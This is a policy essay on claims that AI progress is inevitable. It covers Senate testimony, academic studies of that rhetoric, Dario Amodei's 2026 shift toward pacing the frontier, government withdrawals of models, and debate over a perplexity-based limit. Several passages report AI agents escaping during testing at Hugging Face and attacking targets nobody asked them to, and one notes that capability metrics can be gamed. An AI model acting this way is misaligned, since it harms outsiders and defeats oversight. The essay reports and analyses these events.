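Public opinion is evidence of whether restraint is politically possible. Maas judged in 2022 that public aversion to AI was too weak to slow it down. That judgment now looks out of date, since about six in ten Americans say AI is moving too fast and majorities of both parties want more regulation. But aversion expressed in a poll is much weaker than the sustained opposition that closed Germany's nuclear plants. People can tell a pollster they want AI slowed down without giving up chatbots, changing their vote or paying higher prices.

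These survey results are almost no evidence of whether the fear is justified. Since 2023, fear of extinction has risen by about half among liberals and stayed level among conservatives, though the actual danger is the same for both groups. The 73% of people who share a fear could be wrong, as could the quarter who don't. Anyone who wants to know whether AI agents will escape their makers' control can learn more from 25 replays of one agent's attack than from 2,000 interviews with people who have never seen one.

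## How claims of inevitability have shaped policy

Legislators can learn from polls what voters want, but they also hear from witnesses, advisers and executives, some of whom have told them that nobody can stop AI. Much of this advice is on the public record, and a few researchers have studied it.

### Six Senate hearings

A US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on the oversight of AI in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed the 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She grouped the statements by theme and found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must build it to promote American values.

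Witnesses and senators used the same metaphor. "The AI genie is already out of the bottle," said William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, and Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not call AI inevitable outright, but he described only two options for his company: to release its technology gradually so people could get used to it, or to build "a super powerful AI system in secret" and release it all at once. Leach objects that Altman left out the option of not building it.

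Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said that some experts wanted to pause AI development, but "I don't think it's going to happen", because AI was in a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Leach sees this as an effect of believing that AI is inevitable. But Blumenthal's reason only suggests that companies won't stop by themselves. Congress could still pass laws to stop them, and Blumenthal was leading the hearings on which laws to pass. His remark was also a forecast, and someone can expect no pause while still thinking that Congress could require one.

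The witnesses at that hearing were Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Russell had signed an open letter earlier in 2023 that asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Russell also told the senators that AGI could be worth $14 quadrillion, "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Since he had signed the letter, he evidently thought people could resist that pull for a while.

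Leach argues that the technology industry shaped how senators understood AI, but her evidence is weak. Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing and Dally used it at the third, so Booker did not get it from Dally's testimony. Leach also describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the industry, and in one passage she counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants. But if 21 people testified, ten would be slightly less than half.

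### Unstoppable but easily stifled

Leach points out that industry representatives called AI inevitable but also treated it as so fragile that strict rules would stall it. Christina Montgomery of IBM, for example, asked for "precision regulation" that would reduce risks without hindering innovation. Altman hoped new laws would not stop smaller companies, researchers and open-source developers from innovating.

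The claims that AI is hard to stop and that regulation would easily stifle it are compatible if the first is about AI worldwide and the second is about American AI. Suppose strict American rules hold American companies back for five years, and Chinese companies reach the same level one year later than the Americans would have without the rules. The world then gets the technology only a year late, but American companies lose their lead.

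However, anyone who defends the claims this way has to concede that legislation makes a difference. If American law can decide which country leads, it can also affect who owns the technology and how carefully they build it. The defence also works only if China would not adopt similar rules.

The claims do conflict if a speaker says that American rules could deprive the whole world of a cure for cancer. If one country's rules could do that, the AI that would find the cure is not inevitable.

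### Manifestos and national plans

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps. A statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) represents people who fear extinction, a 2023 manifesto by Marc Andreessen represents people who want to accelerate AI, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics of AI's present harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each camp presents AI's path as predetermined and so narrows the policies that governments consider. On their account, those who fear extinction push for centralised control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some of the critics come to see reform as futile.

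Oldenburg and Papyshev set out to study how the three camps "construct AI's future as inevitable", which assumes in advance that all of them do. Their own findings contradict this for two of the three texts. MIRI wants governments to halt AI development or regulate it strictly, which would be pointless if nothing could stop superintelligence. DAIR thinks people can refuse harmful systems, and Oldenburg and Papyshev write that it does not imagine AI as inevitable.

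In a 2022 study, Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach read policy documents on AI from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and all four concluded that it called for leadership and new policies. But their plans differed with their politics, economies and cultures, so the premise that AI is inevitable does not determine which policies a government chooses.

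Bareis and Katzenbach also describe how such documents can commit a government to AI. Once it has invested, it needs a return, and people expect it to keep the promises it has made. This is one way the belief that AI is inevitable could become self-fulfilling.

Studies of texts cannot show that a belief in inevitability caused any policy. A senator who already opposes a pause may call it impossible because that sounds better than calling it undesirable. A government may describe AI as inevitable to win support for spending it had already planned. To find out whether the claim affects policy, researchers would have to see what happens when influential people stop making it while their interests stay the same.

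### Five policies and what they assume

People have used inevitability to support at least five policies. Each of them needs a further assumption.

| Policy | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| No limits on AI | Limits would do more harm than good even though AI will arrive anyway |
| Racing China | Arriving first brings a lasting advantage, and hurrying does not add more danger than it removes |
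| Adapting to AI and doing nothing else | Policy cannot change AI's design, owners or safeguards |
| Regulating uses instead of development | The serious dangers begin only when people put AI to use |
| Building first in order to build safely | The careful company's AI would prevent a more dangerous one or make it safer |

Of these, adaptation is most closely connected to the premise, because it makes sense to prepare for anything certain to come. Leach quotes the writer Michael Rothschild, who thought capitalism was a natural phenomenon and that being for or against such a thing was "a waste of time and mental energy". But people do more than adapt to natural phenomena. They cannot prevent rivers from flooding, but they build dams and ban houses on flood plains. To justify adapting alone, someone would have to show that AI's form is as fixed as its arrival.

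The case against limiting AI is weaker if AI is inevitable. Opponents of regulation often say that it would deprive the world of new medicines and greater wealth. But if AI will arrive whatever legislators do, so will those benefits, and safety rules can at most delay them or change who profits.

Montgomery asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than "the technology itself". Such rules would cover a bank that used AI to reject loans unfairly. They would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, in which agents escaped while OpenAI was still testing research models. Even if nobody can stop companies from developing AI, governments can require them to isolate their tests, so inevitability is no reason to leave development unregulated.

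People who argue for racing rivals or for building AI first reason that someone worse will build it otherwise. To support that argument, they need to estimate how fast and how careless the rivals are, but people who invoke inevitability often leave those estimates out.

### "Fundamentally untenable"

In 2026 a leading executive changed his position in public. In January Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". His argument had four parts:

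1. The recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power.
2. If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast.
3. If all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.
4. Nobody could persuade those countries to stop, because AI is so valuable and there is no meaningful way to enforce an agreement.

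He added that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". This has little bearing on policy, because it is a claim that powerful AI would arrive eventually, with no date attached. More than 78 years have passed since engineers invented the transistor in 1947, and the claim could still be true if powerful AI were delayed by a decade. The other parts of his argument matter more to governments, because they concern what rivals would do now.

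Even in January, Amodei thought a "slight moderation" of the pace was possible if democracies denied authoritarian countries chips and chip-making equipment. This would slow those countries for a few years, and democracies could use part of their lead to build AI more carefully. He complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even these measures because there was so much money to be made.

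He also wrote that much stronger action might become justified, but only with "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today", which makes his later change of mind less surprising. In the same essay he called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief that nobody can slow AI could be self-fulfilling too, especially when the head of a leading AI company holds it.

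### A government stops two models

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the wise but slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. But the American government moved quickly against his company, Anthropic, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force it to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

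Lawfare recounted these events in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which concluded that companies now needed something like a licence in practice. However, an executive order from June had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before their release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

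The withdrawal shows that a government can make a leading AI company give up sales within days, without a new law. This is evidence against the view that governments have no power over the technology. It also suggests that having only a few frontier companies, as Borretti stresses, makes them easier to control.

But stopping a release is much easier than stopping development. Anthropic had already trained the two models, and it still knew how to build them after taking them away from customers. The company released newer ones within months. The withdrawal also lasted only 19 days, so we can't tell from it whether the government could keep a model off the market for years. And the method works only on models that a company runs on its own computers, so nobody could have withdrawn these two if Anthropic had published their files.

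A ban on releases might still slow development indirectly. Companies pay for new models partly with sales of existing ones, and investors would offer less money if they thought the government might block the product. However, the ban would not stop a company from using an unreleased model to help build the next one, one of the dangers that worried Amodei by September.

### The September essay

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The other was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire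 internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei may also have been under pressure. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's September newsletter. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes The New York Times, which said the essay appeared just days after an employee quit over safety. Amodei did not give the resignation as one of his two reasons, and the timing alone doesn't show that it influenced him.

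His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that others could check whether the companies kept their commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its rivals.

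| | January | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping AI | Untenable | Not part of the plan | "infeasible and undesirable" |
| Slowing AI | Only a "slight moderation" is possible | Necessary | Necessary, with speed limits in law |
| Main reason given | Authoritarian countries would keep going | AI is speeding up, and agents have attacked outsiders | AI is surpassing people in one field after another |
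| How to gain time | Deny chips to authoritarian countries | Agree on limits, first among democracies | Pass a law and begin with voluntary waits |

Amodei changed his mind about how dangerous it would be to continue at full speed, but he did not present new evidence that slowing down was more feasible. In January he objected that rivals would carry on and that nobody could enforce a deal. Neither of his September reasons concerns rivals or enforcement. He admitted that verifying compliance would be difficult and that coordination with authoritarian governments might not be possible.

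This suggests that calling a slowdown "untenable" was never purely a judgment about what people could do. Evidence that a slowdown is more urgent makes it more feasible only if feasibility depends partly on how much people want it. That is a sensible view of politics, but it conflicts with the claim that AI will advance at much the same speed whatever people choose.

The change was also smaller than it sounded. In January he wanted to slow authoritarian countries by a few years and use some of that time for safety. In September he hoped slowing down would gain "even an extra year or two", while American companies kept their lead and the government kept its export controls. Both plans rely on a lead over China to allow time for caution. The September plan added a commitment by Anthropic itself, limits on American companies and an attempt at a wider agreement.

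Amodei also said that the well-known 2023 proposal for a pause had "made little sense", because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year were too weak to deceive people or act coherently as agents, and he compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a fair point about misalignment research, but governments could have used the time for other things, such as setting up inspections, tracking chips and negotiating with China, all of which he wanted in some form by 2026.

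### Rivals agree to slow down together

*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported on 14 September that leaders of other large AI companies had joined the call for a slowdown. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Altman asked the American government to help arrange a coordinated slowdown and suggested that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal.

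The simplest explanation is that the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma. If so, the executives were racing only because their competitors were, and a rule that applied to all of them would give them something they wanted. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, so the companies could not make every useful agreement among themselves.

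A less flattering explanation is that a chief executive who says he would slow down if everyone else did gets credit for caution and gives up nothing unless a deal is reached. Executives who expect an agreement to fail can support it in public just as sincere ones do, so what each company does before any agreement is better evidence of sincerity.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes the admission that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable for companies. But he objects to letting the industry set its own pace, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race while preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown could preserve its lead.

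This is a good reason not to let Anthropic design the rules, but a weaker one for having no rules at all. Amodei asked governments to require outside evaluators at every frontier company. If a leading company supports a limit for selfish reasons, a regulator can accept the limit and change the terms so that they don't favour that company.

Chinese critics made a similar objection about countries. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that Amodei was trying to hang on to a "vanishing market lead" as Chinese models caught up. On 14 September, China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would only hamper good global governance. Amodei had made this reaction more likely by asking China to accept a speed limit while asking the United States not to sell it advanced chips. China could see the offer, like the Baruch Plan, as a way to lock in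 American superiority.

### Two governments that preferred not to

Trump rejected a slowdown too, but he did not say that it was impossible. On 26 September he said that people who wanted one were trying to "stop our progress" while the United States was far ahead of China, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also compared the warnings about AI to what he called hoaxes, including climate change. His objection was nearly the opposite of the inevitability claim, because a slowdown could stop American progress only if it worked. He opposed it because he thought the danger was not real and he valued the American lead.

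China's position, as outsiders described it, did not rest on inevitability either, because it treated the pace of AI investment as China's to decide. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Forlini that China does not need American permission "to accelerate or decelerate" its investments in AI.

Xi and Trump met in Washington in late September, where Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes it as a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline can help two governments avoid misunderstanding an accident, but it doesn't limit what either builds. Days later, Trump said that governing AI with Xi would hurt American companies,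 according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page safety agreement at the White House, where Trump was hosting technology executives. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the agreement calls for several layers of controls, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding". In Basu's summary, its terms are that the companies press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Anthropic's Amodei, who signed the agreement, called it only "a start", and it leaves room for future laws.

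The same day, Trump ordered the federal government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that he was inaugurating "The Era of Super Intelligence". The new name could cause trouble for anyone who wants to ban superintelligence. If officials use the word for every AI system, a ban could seem to cover ordinary systems such as spam filters unless the law defined its terms carefully.

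These events are a weak test of whether claims of inevitability hold back policy. Three of the industry's best-known leaders had publicly supported slowing AI, yet the federal government chose self-regulation a few weeks later. Perhaps national rivalry and money, rather than belief in inevitability, had prevented limits. But a few weeks is a short time for a government to change course, and the executives' earlier statements may have had lasting effects. The White House also adopted one of Amodei's ideas by including outside evaluators in the agreement.

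The refusals supported one of Amodei's January arguments, that countries would not agree to stop. But he had expected authoritarian governments to be the obstacle, and in September his own government was an obstacle too.

### Waiting fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei proposed a law with five main elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier AI more generally. He still considered a halt infeasible and undesirable, because he thought that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. He also rejected the idea that developing AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the size of the risk depends on how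 people build it. He may therefore think that AI's arrival is inevitable, but not that it has to take a particular form.

For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days before such research use.

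Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is far too little. In September he had compared AI companies to a driver who needs to stop in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei to someone who wants to slow the car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote that 85 would have been a better figure than 50.

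A short calculation supports him. Häggström supposes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of models would lead to dangerous capabilities. Waiting before each one would add the following delays:

- 6 × 14 days = 84 days, or 12 weeks.
- 6 × 60 days = 360 days, or about a year.
- 6 × 90 days = 540 days, or about a year and a half.

The proposed law could therefore come close to the "extra year or two" Amodei asked for in September, but Anthropic's voluntary wait could not. Even these figures may be too high, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. They would then be delayed only by the time the newest model would have saved them.

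Amodei called the 14 days an experiment and a first small step. Delaying puts Anthropic at a disadvantage if rivals don't follow, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a call for coordination. But the disadvantage seems modest so far. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh. Investors may have thought that the delays were too short to matter, or that a law would suit Anthropic. Either way, one day's trading doesn't support the idea that investors punish any company that slows down.

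### A limit based on predicting text

On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a proposal for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would move over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. In 2023 Altman had offered the Senate a choice between releasing AI gradually and releasing it suddenly. Leach had accused him of leaving out the option of not building it, which Altman was naming by November 2026.

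To set limits, companies need a way to measure ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and if it always gives it one in five, its perplexity is 5. For *N* words to which the model gives the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, where *n* = *N*, the formula is

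perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*).

Lower perplexity means better predictions. Companies might agree, for example, that none of them would train a model with a perplexity below 5 on a certain set of texts until it had met the safety conditions. The measure is attractive partly because it is a single number that changes fairly smoothly as models improve, so companies could tell when they were approaching a limit.

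Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For instance, a company that wanted to stay above the limit could exclude text like that in the test from its training data. The model would then predict that text badly but might still be excellent at hacking.

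Kaplan also warned that the measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This training can make an agent much better at its work without improving its predictions of text, so a limit on perplexity would barely restrain it. Järviniemi and colleagues also suspect that rewards for finishing tasks taught Mythos 5 to talk itself into attacking strangers. If they are right, companies that obeyed the limit could end up relying more on training that makes their agents dangerous.
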